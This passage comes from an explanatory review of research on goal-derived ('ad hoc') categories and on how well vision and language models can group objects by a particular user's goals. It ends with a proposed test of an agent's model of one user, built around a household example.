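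Verheyen and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the diet result. Some students may have wanted to gain weight, or they may have missed the "not" in "things not to eat or drink". An agent that saw only the selections couldn't tell which explanation was right and would need to ask.

For things to put in your car, the statistical criterion barely favoured two groups over one (3,861 against 3,868). The researchers could not identify how the smaller group, 9% of the students, made their selections, and they describe it as a "rest" group of people who don't fit the main pattern. Wedding gifts are harder for an agent because the largest of the three groups was a rest group. An agent that knew someone belonged to it would still know very little about which gifts they had in mind.

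The other four categories were things for baking an apple pie, things to take to the beach, ways to win an election and gardening tools. One group was enough for each, so differences in standard could account for the differences between students. But finding one group doesn't by itself show that people agree, because the criterion also favoured one group every time in a simulation where each of 254 imaginary people had their own random ordering of the objects. When people share no pattern, an extra group doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the criterion's penalty for adding it.

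The simulated $\beta$ values stayed between about −0.6 and 0.7, while the real ones typically ran from −3 to 3, so the shared order in the four categories seems to be real. A few people with an unusual criterion could still go unnoticed in a single group, and an average works badly for those users.

The students also judged what belonged in a category, not what they would save themselves. Someone who owns no heirlooms may still agree that they are things people rescue from a fire. The researchers analysed each category separately and didn't test whether a student who chose necessities in the fire also chose speed over comfort on the way to London. Others could check this because, according to the codebook, each student's rows match across categories. If criteria do carry over, an agent could learn about a user's packing from their travel bookings.

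### How work and experience shape groupings

An agent might be able to infer something about a user's criteria in advance from their occupation. In 1997, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran asked tree experts to put together the trees that "go together by nature". According to Proffitt's summary in *Differences in Conceptual Organization Among Types of Wine Experts* (2008), taxonomists mostly followed scientific classification, maintenance workers relied on the trees' physical form, and landscapers used practical groups, such as good shade trees. The task didn't include a landscaping goal, so the landscapers seem to have brought one from work.

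But the landscapers didn't appear to use these groups when they reasoned about trees. The maintenance workers' groups predicted the landscapers' reasoning better than the landscapers' own groups did. So knowing how someone sorts things may not be enough to predict how they will reason about them in another task.

Experience can also affect which members seem best. In *Tall is typical* (2000), Lynch, Coley and Medin found that tree experts' typicality judgments followed ideals such as height rather than closeness to the average tree. "Tree" is an ordinary taxonomic category, so this is another case where people judge typicality by an ideal that the category's everyday name doesn't indicate.

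A 2005 study of fishermen, which Proffitt also describes, suggests that these differences do not just reflect what each group knows. Menominee fishermen relied more on ecology when they sorted fish than did majority-culture fishermen from a neighbouring town. When the researchers asked both groups to sort the fish by habitat, their sorts no longer differed significantly. Both groups knew where the fish lived, but they differed in whether they used that knowledge unprompted. Two users may likewise agree once an agent names the criterion, even though they would have organised the same things differently on their own.

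Proffitt expected wine connoisseurs, retailers and winemakers to categorise wine differently, since they drink, sell and produce it respectively. Thirty experts sorted 40 wine labels into groups and subgroups and named each group. They could then re-sort the labels in up to two other ways. The most common groups were based on colour, region and grape. Experts often mixed these within a single sort, and sometimes within a single category.

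Several months later, 24 of them returned for more tasks. In one, they judged which other wines were likely to share a property. The categories they used depended more on the property than on their type of expertise. Ross and Murphy found a similar pattern with undergraduates and food, in experiments that Proffitt reviews. Students told that a cookie contains some enzyme tended to expect it in a biscuit, while those told that people eat cookies at a ceremony were more likely to expect ice cream there.

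The wine study therefore suggests that an agent shouldn't rely on job titles. If a retailer and a winemaker are answering the same specific question, the question may be a better guide to the relevant grouping than their professions are. However, the study had only thirty participants across three types of expert, so it could have missed a modest effect of profession.

Studies of experts also can't show that the work caused the difference, because people who already see trees as sources of shade may be more likely to become landscapers. Chin-Parker (2010) avoided this problem in *(Category) Learning by Doing* by randomly assigning people to tasks. Participants handled each of eight imitation circuit boards twice. One group completed the boards with flexible wire connectors and another with rigid metal ones. The arrangement of open and capped posts determined where the wires could go, while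 the parts near the posts determined where the rigid pieces could go. A third group learned to classify the boards as one of two types.

Afterwards everyone saw photographs of new boards in pairs and said whether the two were of the same type. The percentages who answered "same" were:

| What the two boards had in common | Wire connectors | Rigid connectors | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| both features | 94 | 86 | 83 |
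| only the feature relevant to wires | 90 | 15 | 46 |
| only the feature relevant to rigid pieces | 4 | 86 | 36 |
| neither | 1 | 11 | 19 |

The two groups with connectors worked on the same boards and had the same instruction to complete them, but their different tools were enough to give them nearly opposite answers in the middle rows. They largely agreed when both features matched or neither did, so a test with only those pairs would have missed the difference. The photographs came straight after a short task, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The result does make it more plausible that years of work with trees can change how someone groups them.

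### When an average is good enough

An agent should still consider what people in general do. Barsalou's early experiments showed that people agree about the best members of ad hoc categories roughly as much as they do about those of taxonomic ones. There can still be hidden groups, because people with different criteria can make many of the same choices, as Ruth and Tom do with the pictures.

An average across people should work well when the goal leaves little room for different criteria. All but one of the 254 students included a baking tin among the things for making an apple pie, so an agent that fetches one for a new user is very unlikely to be wrong. About half included a ladle, so it's less clear whether the agent should fetch that too. The students seem to have agreed on which objects fit the goal better, so the agent mainly needs to learn how inclusive this user is, and the user's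 judgments of a couple of borderline objects may be enough.

When people form different categories for the same goal, the average is still a sensible starting point. The calculation about Tom included the assumption that 70% of people prefer keepsakes, and six choices were enough to overturn it. The agent should be more careful when a mistake would be hard to undo. Buying the comfortable ticket for someone who wanted the fast one may cost them a fee, but if the agent leaves the wrong box in a burning house, they can't get it back.

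Averages may also work less well for experts in their own field. Proffitt describes a study in which Boster and Johnson had fishermen and novices sort drawings of fish. The novices agreed with one another more than the fishermen did, even though greater knowledge often brings greater agreement. The novices could judge only by shape, while the fishermen could also consider how the fish behave and what they are good for, and differed in how much weight they gave each. A keen cook may therefore need a more personal model for kitchen tasks than someone who rarely cooks.

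The students in Verheyen and colleagues' study were also probably more alike than an agent's users would be. Few are likely to have had children, a mortgage or a house full of their own belongings. A sample that included parents, pensioners and people who work from home might well split further over what to save from a fire, and perhaps over some of the categories where one group was enough.

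## What AI systems can do when the grouping criterion changes

To rescue the right things for both Ruth and Tom, an agent would have to group the same objects in two ways. Researchers have had moderate success building vision models that compare or sort the same images differently depending on the context. AI systems from 2025 and early 2026 did much worse when they had to work out which objects would serve a goal, especially if the obvious object was missing or broken. These tests also have one right answer for everybody, so a good score wouldn't show that a system could group objects differently for Ruth and Tom.

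### Changing similarity with a context image

The model that picked the canoe as the odd one out when the context was a deer is a direct attempt to make similarity depend on context. Born and colleagues trained it on about a million examples from a collection of human judgments about ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For each triplet, it works as follows:

1. An existing vision model, which the training leaves unchanged, turns the context image and the three triplet images into lists of 768 numbers.
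2. A learned transformation, the same for every context, adjusts the three triplet embeddings and scales each to length 1. The results are the $\tilde{x}$ in the formula below.
3. A single network layer turns the context image's embedding into a matrix $B_c$ with 16 or 32 rows. Each row picks out a direction in the embedding space that matters in this context.
4. The model compares each pair of images along those directions only:

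$$s(i,j\mid c)=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j=(B_c\tilde{x}_i)\cdot(B_c\tilde{x}_j),\qquad A_c=B_c^{\top}B_c$$

5. The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining image is the odd one out.

Training adjusts the transformation and the layer to make people's actual choices more probable. It also penalises moving $A_c$ far from the identity matrix, because the identity matrix would leave the ordinary cosine unchanged. The context therefore affects similarity only to the extent that it improves the predictions.

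Born and colleagues compared three versions of each vision model on new trials: the unchanged model, a model with only the fixed transformation from step 2, and the full model. They also used versions that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already fine-tuned to match people's goal-free judgments. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Vision model | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | With context |
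|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on human judgments | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned on human judgments | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on human judgments | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The "up to 15%" gain in the paper's abstract is relative. The fine-tuned SigLIP's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.5%, which is 9 percentage points, or 15% of the starting figure. In absolute terms, the context added about 7 to 10 points.

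The bottom half of the table shows that the context helped the fine-tuned models about as much as it helped the others, even though the fine-tuned models had already learned to judge similarity more as people do. This matters for goal-free tests because the models had learned to match people's default judgments more closely without learning how those judgments change.

It is less clear that the model learned to reweight features. The participants never chose an odd one out. They picked the two images most similar to the central one, and the researchers assumed that those two were also more similar to each other than to the rest, an assumption they list among the study's limitations. A model could therefore predict the answers just by finding the image least like the context. The formula allows exactly this. If $v$ is the context image's own embedding and $A_c=vv^{\top}$, then

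$$s(i,j\mid c)=(\tilde{x}_i\cdot v)(\tilde{x}_j\cdot v)$$

and, as long as the similarities are positive, the winning pair is the two images closest to the context. Suppose the similarity to the deer is 0.6 for the dog, 0.4 for the horse-drawn cart and 0.1 for the canoe. The dog and the cart score 0.24, the dog and the canoe 0.06, and the cart and the canoe 0.04, so the canoe is the odd one out.

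Born and colleagues compared the full model only with models that don't receive the context image, so some or all of the gain could come from the shortcut of rejecting the image least like the context. They also show that the model treats animals as more alike and vehicles as less alike when the deer is the context, but the shortcut would have that effect too. A baseline that always uses the shortcut would help show how much of the gain it explains.

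The shortcut wouldn't help with the internal goals that Born and colleagues leave to future work, because the things to save from a fire don't look like a fire. In principle, the same formula could handle such goals if the matrix were computed from a sentence such as "the house is on fire" instead of a photograph. The training data would then have to include choices people made with the goal in mind.

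### Sorting the same images in several ways

A user could give a model a few examples instead of showing it the context, and let it work out what they have in common. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a system in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*. Their opening example is Barsalou's garage sale. Someone labels a pair of shoes as something to sell, and the system should find the other things in the scene that could be sold, including kinds it has no label for, such as hats and suitcases.

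Their system, OAK, builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a description of it get similar embeddings. OAK leaves CLIP itself frozen. All it learns is a set of 50 context tokens, extra inputs that enter CLIP alongside the pieces of the image and change which parts of the image it focuses on. For the context "mood", for example, training goes like this:

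1. The researchers label 16 images for each of two moods. Two other moods have neither labels nor names, and several hundred further images are unlabelled.
2. Training adjusts the tokens so that images with the same label get similar embeddings, and so do two altered copies of the same image.
3. A language model sees the names of the known moods and suggests others that might occur in the collection.
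4. A clustering algorithm sorts all the images into groups and matches each group with one of the names.
5. Training pulls each image towards the text embedding of its group's name. The clustering then runs again, and the process repeats.

The system never learns that the context is called "mood". Every other context has its own set of tokens, trained the same way, and switching contexts means swapping one set for another.

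Wang and colleagues tested OAK on photographs of people that carry three kinds of label: 40 actions, 10 types of location and 4 moods. One photograph shows a child drinking in a bedroom, and the right answers for it include "drinking" for the action and "residential area" for the location. Besides accuracy in each context, they measured what they call Omni accuracy, the share of images that a system labels correctly in every context:

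$$\text{Omni}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{c}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,c}=y_i^{\,c}\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i^{\,c}$ is the system's label for image $i$ in context $c$, and $y_i^{\,c}$ is the correct label. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so a single mistake makes the product 0. This measure suits systems that must switch criteria, because a system with one fixed way of grouping images could score well in one context and fail in the others.

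OAK reached 70% on this measure. CLIP reached 43% without any training, choosing among the known names and a language model's suggestions. GCD, an earlier method that clusters images by visual features without using text, reached 52%.

These figures come from a single choice of labelled images and only about 128 test images, because few photographs had all three kinds of label. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random choices of labelled images, OAK's score fell to an average of 49.7% (standard deviation 14.9 points), while GCD averaged 45.3% (standard deviation 10.1 points). The paper says that OAK's margins exceed the standard deviations, but on this measure the margin is 4.4 points, which is smaller than either standard deviation.

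The evidence is better for the separate contexts. Over the five runs, OAK averaged 84% for actions, 82% for locations and 69% for moods, against 75%, 79% and 46% for GCD. If mistakes in one context were unrelated to mistakes in another, OAK would get about 48% of images right in all three, which is close to the measured result. OAK also did better on a larger set of computer-generated scenes, sorted by texture, colour, shape and number of objects. On average, it got all four right for 27% of those images, compared with 18% for GCD.

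A user can also state the criterion in words. Wang and colleagues describe IC|TC, in which a vision-language model captions every image according to the user's criterion and a language model then turns the captions into named groups. They took the location and mood labels in their test from the IC|TC work. They also describe OpenSMC, which looks for possible criteria by itself. They object that both methods produce groups that reflect the biases of the captioning models. But telling an assistant the criterion is much easier than labelling 32 photographs, which someone whose house is on fire has no time to do.

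### Why sorting by mood isn't like choosing what to sell

OAK's test contexts are action, location, mood, texture, colour, shape and number, which are all attributes rather than goals. Sorting by an attribute differs from judging what serves a goal in ways that matter for a user model.

When people sort photographs by location, every photograph belongs in a group, and the picture usually shows which one. A photograph may not show whether an item should be kept or sold at a garage sale, because that depends on the owner and their plans. An owner might sell one of two pairs of shoes that look identical and keep the other because it still fits.

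Groups based on a goal also have better and worse members in a way that groups based on an attribute don't. Some things are much better to sell than others, and the seller may have only one table to put them on, whereas a photograph of a kitchen is no better an answer to "where is this?" than a photograph of a market. As with celery and diet foods, a system that finds the right group for a goal still has to rank its members.

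OAK's way of extending a category also suits attributes better than goals. Its language model gets the names of known classes and proposes more of the same kind, so "drinking" and "phoning" lead to other actions. Someone preparing a garage sale might point to a cot, ski boots and a bread maker. A list of similar things would contain more furniture, footwear and kitchen appliances. But if the family is selling these items because it no longer uses them, the next one may be a piano that nobody plays.

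OAK also doesn't select which context applies. The experimenters load the mood tokens when they want to group by mood. An agent would have to detect a change of criterion from the situation, or from a remark about needing space in the garage.

### Choosing an object for a task

Some computer vision researchers have studied how to group objects by goal, without calling the groups ad hoc categories. In *What Object Should I Use?*, Sawatzky, Souri and colleagues (2019) created COCO-Tasks, a dataset of about 40,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They chose 14 tasks, including serving wine, digging a hole, and getting potatoes out of a fire. For each photograph, five trained annotators marked any objects they would use for the task, and an object counted as correct if most of them marked it.

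The chosen objects form goal-derived categories. Those chosen for getting potatoes out of a fire came from 30 of the 80 kinds of object in the photographs. The choice also depends on what else is in the photograph. When the goal was to reach a high shelf by stepping on something, the annotators chose a table in one photograph but passed over a table in another because there was a chair. People would give the two tables much the same similarity ratings.

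The researchers scored systems by average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks all the chosen objects above all the others. Given the location of every object, a rule that always picked the kind of object people most often choose for the task scored 0.386. A system that judged each object by its appearance scored 0.616, and the full system, which also compared the objects in a scene, scored 0.742. Picking the most common category of object is therefore not enough, even with a simple goal and no differences between users. The full system's score fell to 0.326 when it also had to find the objects, but object detection has improved a good deal since 2019.

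Sawatzky and colleagues report that two annotators agreed about whether to choose an object at least 86% of the time on every task. Agreement is high partly because most objects are useless for most tasks, and people agree about many of those. For opening a bottle of beer, the majority chose about 6% of the objects of the relevant kinds. Two people who each picked 6% at random would agree roughly 89% of the time, and the annotators agreed 92% of the time. For serving wine, chance agreement would be about 68%, and the annotators agreed 96% of the time. People apparently share an idea of what to serve wine in and differ more about how to open a bottle without an opener. The dataset keeps only the majority's choice, so a system can't learn those differences from it.

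Later systems have used language models to work out what a task requires. *CoTDet* (2023) extracts from a language model the visual features that would make an object suitable, then looks for objects that have them. This is a practical attempt to work out how a goal makes certain properties relevant, a problem Barsalou thought very difficult. The paper warns that the language model's biases may lead the system to prefer commonly used tools, which would be a drawback whenever the usual tool isn't available. *TaskCLIP* (2024) describes a test of whether a system can transfer what it has learned to a task with a similar purpose, such as from serving wine to serving a cocktail. Both papers still rely on the same 14 tasks.

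*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 multimodal models on a wider range of tasks. In each of more than 1,000 questions, the model is given a task and a picture of numbered objects, and told that nothing else is available. The model answers with the numbers of the objects it would use, or "None". Five people answered the questions for comparison.

| What the question requires | GPT-5 | o3 | People, lowest to highest |
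|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the usual tool | 90% | 93% | 92–96% |
| Choosing the tool with the right properties | 64% | 67% | 88–94% |
| Combining tools | 50% | 47% | 85–91% |
| Noticing that a tool doesn't work | 37% | 23% | 90–94% |
| Finding a substitute | 46% | 50% | 82–89% |
| All questions | 62% | 62% | 88–93% |

The models nearly matched people when the picture contained the ordinary tool for the job, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables. Those questions require only the established link between an object and its function. The models fell far behind when they had to build the category themselves. In one such question, the task is to tighten a flat-head screw without a screwdriver, and the answer is a coin, which has little in common with a screwdriver except that it can turn the screw.

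GPT-5 and o3 did worst on questions about broken tools, such as a cracked plunger. A small model called Prismatic-7B scored highest on these questions, at 56%, but Zhang and colleagues found that it strongly tended to answer "None" to everything. It scored under 13% overall.

GPT-5 and o3 are old models by now, and more recent ones may do much better. *Beyond APIs* (2026) provides some newer evidence. It gave 13 models pictures of real scenes and asked them to list every tool they could see, then gave them a task and asked them to choose the tools for it and plan how to use them. Only 4 of the 13 models did better at selecting tools for the task than at listing everything, even though the task rules out most of the objects and should make selection easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most answers that exactly matched the reference, at only 21%. A single wrong step prevents an exact match, so this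 figure probably understates how often the models chose roughly the right tools.

### Language models and the burning house

Ad hoc categories were once a hard case for language models in theory. *Getting Situated* (Edinger and Goldstone, 2022) explains in its abstract that these categories come from acting in the world to achieve goals, which a system that learns from language alone has never done. Even so, one might expect language models to do better when the task is in words, because they have read about far more goals than photographs could show.

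Edinger and Goldstone's results seemed to support this. They asked several language models to complete ad hoc categories from the television quiz *Family Feud*, such as things children often lose, and compared the answers with people's. Hambric, Jones and Kumar (2025) report in *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories* that only one answer in 20 was correct. This is weak evidence about what current models can do, because the study predates ChatGPT and the model that came closest to people, BERT, dates from 2018.

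Hambric and colleagues studied how people recall members of a category, and whether similarity between words can predict the order. Participants had a minute to type as many members as they could. The researchers collected around 600 usable lists for animals and 570 for things to rescue from a burning home. They tried to predict each item on a list from how common the word is and how similar its embedding is to the previous item's. For example, "tiger" is more likely than "trout" to follow "lion".

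They compared the best version of this model for each category with one that predicts at random, using the Bayesian information criterion from the study of hidden groups. The median improvement was 70 points for animals and 32 for occupations, but only 9 for the burning home and 3 for excuses for being late. Part of the drop must come from shorter lists, because people named about seven fewer items in the ad hoc categories and each item contributes to the total. The embeddings also seem not to have captured what the excuses had in common. The similarity was 0.64 between "snow storm" and "ice storm", but only 0.24 between "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm", which are nearly the same excuse.

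The model behind these embeddings assigns each phrase the same list of numbers whatever the goal. Asking a chat model is a quite different test, as the gap between Qwen's cosines and its answers suggested. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini how typical items were of their categories. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with norms from American adults, but the categories were ordinary ones such as fruit and vehicles. Testing whether the same holds for ideals would require asking a model how good an example of "things to rescue" a photo album is, and comparing its ratings with those that Voorspoels and colleagues collected.

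*Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, 2025) proposes the word game Codenames as a test of language models. A player has to find a one-word clue that links several words on the table without suggesting the wrong ones. Linking words for a partner is a real goal that requires new groupings each time, but the goal is the same in every game, so the test can't show how a model's groupings change when the goal does.

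### Whether the goal changes the weights or only the answer

A model could give the right answer for a new goal without treating the options as a person with that goal would. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with shopping decisions, where the relevant features are easy to vary. Their starting point is a theory of how people choose between a cheaper and a better product, such as two jars of jam. The value of jar $j$ is

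$$u_j=\alpha_Q\,q_j-\alpha_P\,p_j$$

where $q_j$ is its quality, $p_j$ is its price, and $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are the weights on each. According to the theory, someone buying jam first decides what kind of purchase this is. If it is a treat, quality gets more weight, and if it is a staple, price does. This is the weighted sum of features again, with the purpose of the purchase in place of the fire.

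The researchers wrote choices for 100 products and added a sentence suggesting either a treat or a practical purchase. For example, the shopper either had just earned a small reward or had no special reason to buy. They put about 140,000 questions to 12 language models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. These choices alone suggest that the models understand what a treat is, but they don't show whether the models changed how much weight they gave to price and quality. To test that, the researchers varied the price and quality of the better product in small steps and measured how strongly each model's preference responded. They could do this for ten of the models, with five kinds of cue each. The treat made a model both less sensitive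 to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both sensitivities moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the other 62%. If each sensitivity had gone up or down at random, 25% of the combinations would have fitted the theory.

This matters to someone who relies on an agent. Suppose two agents normally give price and quality equal weight. When the purchase is a treat, one agent doubles the weight on quality, while the other keeps the weights the same and adds 3 points to the more expensive option's score.

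| Fancy jar compared with the standard one | Doubles the weight on quality | Adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points better, costs 4 more | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, buys it | 3 − 4 + 3 = 2, buys it |
| 1 point better, costs 3 more | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, leaves it | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1, buys it |

Both agents buy the first jar, so a test with only that jar would score them equally. With the second jar, the agent that adds points pays a lot for jam that is hardly any better. It has learned that treats are expensive, but a user who wants a treat wants something good.

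No people answered these questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and from earlier experiments on shoppers. If the theory is wrong about people, the models may be more human-like than they appear. The analysis of weights excludes GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because they don't provide the probabilities it needs. All the models favored lower prices and higher quality in both situations. Their difficulty was specifically in changing the balance between the two to suit the purpose of the purchase. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step before answering were reliably closer to the human pattern.

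### Whose answer counts as correct

The task in the Inverness example is packing, and an agent that can't pack at all won't pack well for a particular person. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) tested models as household agents and scored them out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68 for selecting gifts, 23 for tidying rooms and 12 for preparing baggage. The tasks had many parts, so the low scores for tidying and packing may have more to do with perception and planning than with knowing what belongs in a suitcase.

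The benchmark doesn't score an agent against one person's habits, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent could pack for a user who thinks of prescription tablets first or for one who thinks of a laptop. None of the other studies described here tests an agent on one user's ad hoc categories either. COCO-Tasks uses the majority's choice, PhysToolBench uses an answer its designers chose, and OAK's photographs have one correct mood each.

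The data that Born and colleagues used come closest to allowing such a test, because each trial records the choice of a single participant. The model learns from all the participants together and computes the same matrix $A_c$ for everyone. But the researchers divided the data so that each person contributed to both the training and the test trials. Someone could therefore let the matrix depend on the person $u$ as well as on the context,

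$$s(i,j\mid c,u)=\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_{c,u}\,\tilde{x}_j$$

and check whether it predicts that person's remaining choices better than the shared matrix does. This is a proposal, and it would still use pictures as contexts instead of goals. If knowing the person didn't help even with a million judgments to learn from, people may differ little in how they respond to a picture of a deer. They could still disagree about what to carry out of a fire.

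## Choosing tasks, items and goals for a test of a user model

*UserToolBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer a user's preferences from past interactions without seeing a profile of that user. It mostly covers stable preferences and leaves conflicts between goals, temporary exceptions and context-dependent priorities to future work. What someone would save from a fire depends on such priorities.

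This test is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, usually to study people in general or to find out which products compete, but nobody seems to have combined them to test an agent's model of one person.

### The procedure

1. The researchers and the user choose a set of objects that the user owns and a set of goals from the user's life.
2. The user looks at the objects three at a time and picks the odd one out, with no goal in mind.
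3. On another day, the user judges the same objects again, this time with each goal in mind.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of answers and select the questions for the test.
5. The agent receives what it would normally know about the user, such as past messages and bookings, but none of the answers it has to predict.
6. The agent predicts what the user answered.

The user answers first so that the agent's suggestions can't influence the user. The questions without a goal come before those with one, because someone who has just imagined a fire may keep thinking about what they couldn't replace.

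The agent has to predict this user's answers, which may differ from the most sensible ones. If the user would go back for a box of letters and leave the passport, the agent should predict the letters, even if it would advise taking the passport.

### What to ask the user

Several tasks could supply the user's answers in step 3:

| Task | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Naming things that serve the goal | What comes to mind without prompting | Things the user wants but forgot |
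| Saying whether each object belongs | Where the category ends | Which members matter most |
| Ranking the objects | The user's ideal | Where the category ends |
| Picking the odd one out with the goal in mind | Whether the goal changes a grouping | The reason for the change |
| Naming the category behind a set of objects | Which goal the user sees in the set | Which other objects would serve that goal |
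| Choosing a substitute for a missing object | What makes the object useful | Anything that has no substitute |

Naming items is closest to what an assistant does when a user tells it to "pack what I need", but it depends heavily on memory. When Barsalou gave students 15 seconds per category, they wrote down an average of 5.67 members of common categories and 4.22 members of ad hoc ones. In his recall experiment, students remembered words from 10.75 of the twelve ad hoc categories once they saw the category names again, up from 7.33. A user may leave something off a packing list because they forgot it, and an agent that adds it is doing its job. The user should therefore also judge a list of objects that includes things they didn't name.

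Yes-or-no judgments are quick but unreliable near the edge of a category. Agreement among Barsalou's students about whether five borderline items belonged was only .17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .96 for the other items in the same sets. One person may also waver over such items, so it makes sense to ask about them twice.

A ranking is more useful if it includes objects outside the category. The students in Barsalou's study agreed to some extent (.37) even on the order of clear non-members. If an agent helping a user pack a suitcase can identify the objects the user only just left out, it can suggest what to add if there is room.

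The user can pick the odd one out of three objects both with and without a goal in mind, so a change in the answer can't come from a change in the task. The closest existing work is by Born and colleagues, who used a picture as the context. However, if two of the objects serve the goal and one doesn't, the answer will mostly repeat the user's yes-or-no judgments about which objects serve it. This task is therefore best for showing that a goal has changed how the user groups objects, while the other tasks are better for learning what the user wants.

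In the reverse task, the agent sees the objects and has to name the category by saying what they are for. The students Barsalou tested often saw different categories in the same items when the items came without a story, so a label that differs from the user's isn't necessarily bad. The user could judge whether the agent's label fits.

The substitute task comes from market research. *Customer-Oriented Approaches to Identifying Product-Markets* (Day, Shocker and Srivastava, 1979) describes a study in which researchers asked scotch drinkers what they would do if scotch weren't available in various situations, such as a large cocktail party in the early evening. In some situations they preferred white wine, apparently because it suited the occasion, though most people would say that scotch is more like other whiskies. Similarly, a user who would replace a missing raincoat with an umbrella wants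 to stay dry, while one who would replace it with a fleece wants to stay warm. The task doesn't work for a photo album in a fire, which the user wants to save because nothing could replace it.

### What memory errors can add

In all of these tasks, the user knows that the researchers are interested in how objects fit a goal. Memory errors can reveal a grouping without anyone asking about it. In one experiment, 49 students named three friends who helped them keep fit and three who didn't. A week later, some made sentences out of words related to fitness, such as "healthy" and "exercise", while the others used neutral words. All of them then read 24 sentences, each naming one of the six friends, and took a surprise test on which friend each sentence had named.

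After the fitness words, students made 13% of the possible mix-ups between two friends who both helped with fitness or both didn't, but only 7% of those between a friend who helped and one who didn't. After neutral words, the figures were 10% and 9%. The fitness words seem to have led students to group their friends by how useful they were for keeping fit.

A second experiment, with 36 students, used words about academic achievement that flashed up too briefly to notice. The students then rated two friends as more alike if both helped with achievement or if neither did. Their ratings didn't shift this way for friends who helped with fitness, so the effect was specific to the goal.

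This is useful evidence that goals can change how people group things even when nobody tells them to use the goal. It is less useful for testing a model of one user, because the students made only about eleven errors each, which is too few to show much about any one of them. An agent that can reread the whole conversation also need not make such errors.

### One household and three goals

Suppose the user is called Joan and the test uses 12 things from her home. The rows below show each item's kind, and the columns show which goal it serves for her. The dog stays with a neighbour when she travels. Only the tablets have two uses.

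| Kind of thing | Leaving in a fire | Garage sale | A week's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | photo album, letters | cookbook | novel |
| Electrical | laptop | stereo, bread maker | |
| Medicine and toiletries | tablets | | tablets, toothbrush |
| Clothing | | ski jacket | raincoat |
| Animals | dog | | |

Without a goal, Joan will probably group things by row. With a goal, she should group the things in that column. These are some of the triplets, with the odd one out in each case:

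| Triplet | No goal | Goal | With the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| tablets, photo album, novel | tablets | fire | novel |
| tablets, photo album, novel | tablets | trip | photo album |
| laptop, stereo, dog | dog | fire | stereo |
| cookbook, letters, ski jacket | ski jacket | garage sale | letters |
| raincoat, ski jacket, toothbrush | toothbrush | trip | ski jacket |
| photo album, letters, bread maker | bread maker | fire | bread maker |
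| stereo, bread maker, dog | dog | garage sale | dog |
| tablets, toothbrush, cookbook | cookbook | trip | cookbook |

The first triplet is especially useful because each object is the odd one out in one of the situations, so an agent can't get all three answers right with one fixed idea of how the objects relate.

The last three rows are control triplets, in which the goal doesn't change the answer. Without them, an agent could do well by avoiding the obvious answer whenever someone mentions a goal.

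### Which triplets to keep

Twelve objects make 220 triplets, so there are 660 combinations of a triplet with one of the three goals. In 166 of them, exactly two of the objects serve the goal, which makes the third the odd one out. If Joan's answers without a goal follow the rows of the table, the goal changes the answer in 52 of these and leaves it the same in 20. In the other 94, the three objects are all of different kinds or all of the same kind, so there is no clear answer without the goal. Only 8% of the 660 combinations have a clear answer with the goal and a different clear answer without it, so a test made of random combinations would consist mostly of uninformative questions.

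The reason for keeping those 52 comes from research on vision models. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed comparing models on images that they classify differently, because a person's answer is then evidence against at least one of them. Here, the comparison is between an agent that ignores the goal and an agent that uses it. If Joan would leave the novel and save the tablets and the album, her answer is evidence against the agent that ignores the goal.

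The choice of items can determine whether a test separates models, and even items that people judge consistently may fail to do so. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six neural networks by how well they predicted people's judgments of how different two faces look. No network clearly beat all the others on random pairs of faces, or on pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, even though people judged the wide-range pairs very consistently. On pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, one network predicted people's judgments significantly better than the other five, and a second set of such pairs gave the same result.

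The final selection should use Joan's actual answers rather than the rows of the table. She might pair the cookbook with the bread maker because both are for the kitchen, which would change several of the answers she gives when no goal is stated. She might also decide that the dog is the odd one out in a fire because it can walk out by itself.

Selecting triplets because Joan's two answers differ can also pick up her mistakes. Suppose she gives an answer she doesn't mean 5% of the time, and a goal doesn't change her intended answer to any of the 220 triplets. Her two answers would still differ on about 21 of them, and the researchers would mistake those for changed groupings. To avoid this, Joan should answer the selected triplets again on another day, and the researchers should keep only those where she gives the same two answers again.

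### How the agent learns the goal

Joan needs to know the goal to answer, but the agent doesn't have to receive it in the same form. The researchers could name the goal, imply it in a short story, or leave the agent to infer it from Joan's history.

The simplest option is to name the goal. The researchers tell the agent that Joan is leaving her home because of a fire, so any mistakes are about what she would save. An agent that does well on this version might still need someone to tell it the goal every time.

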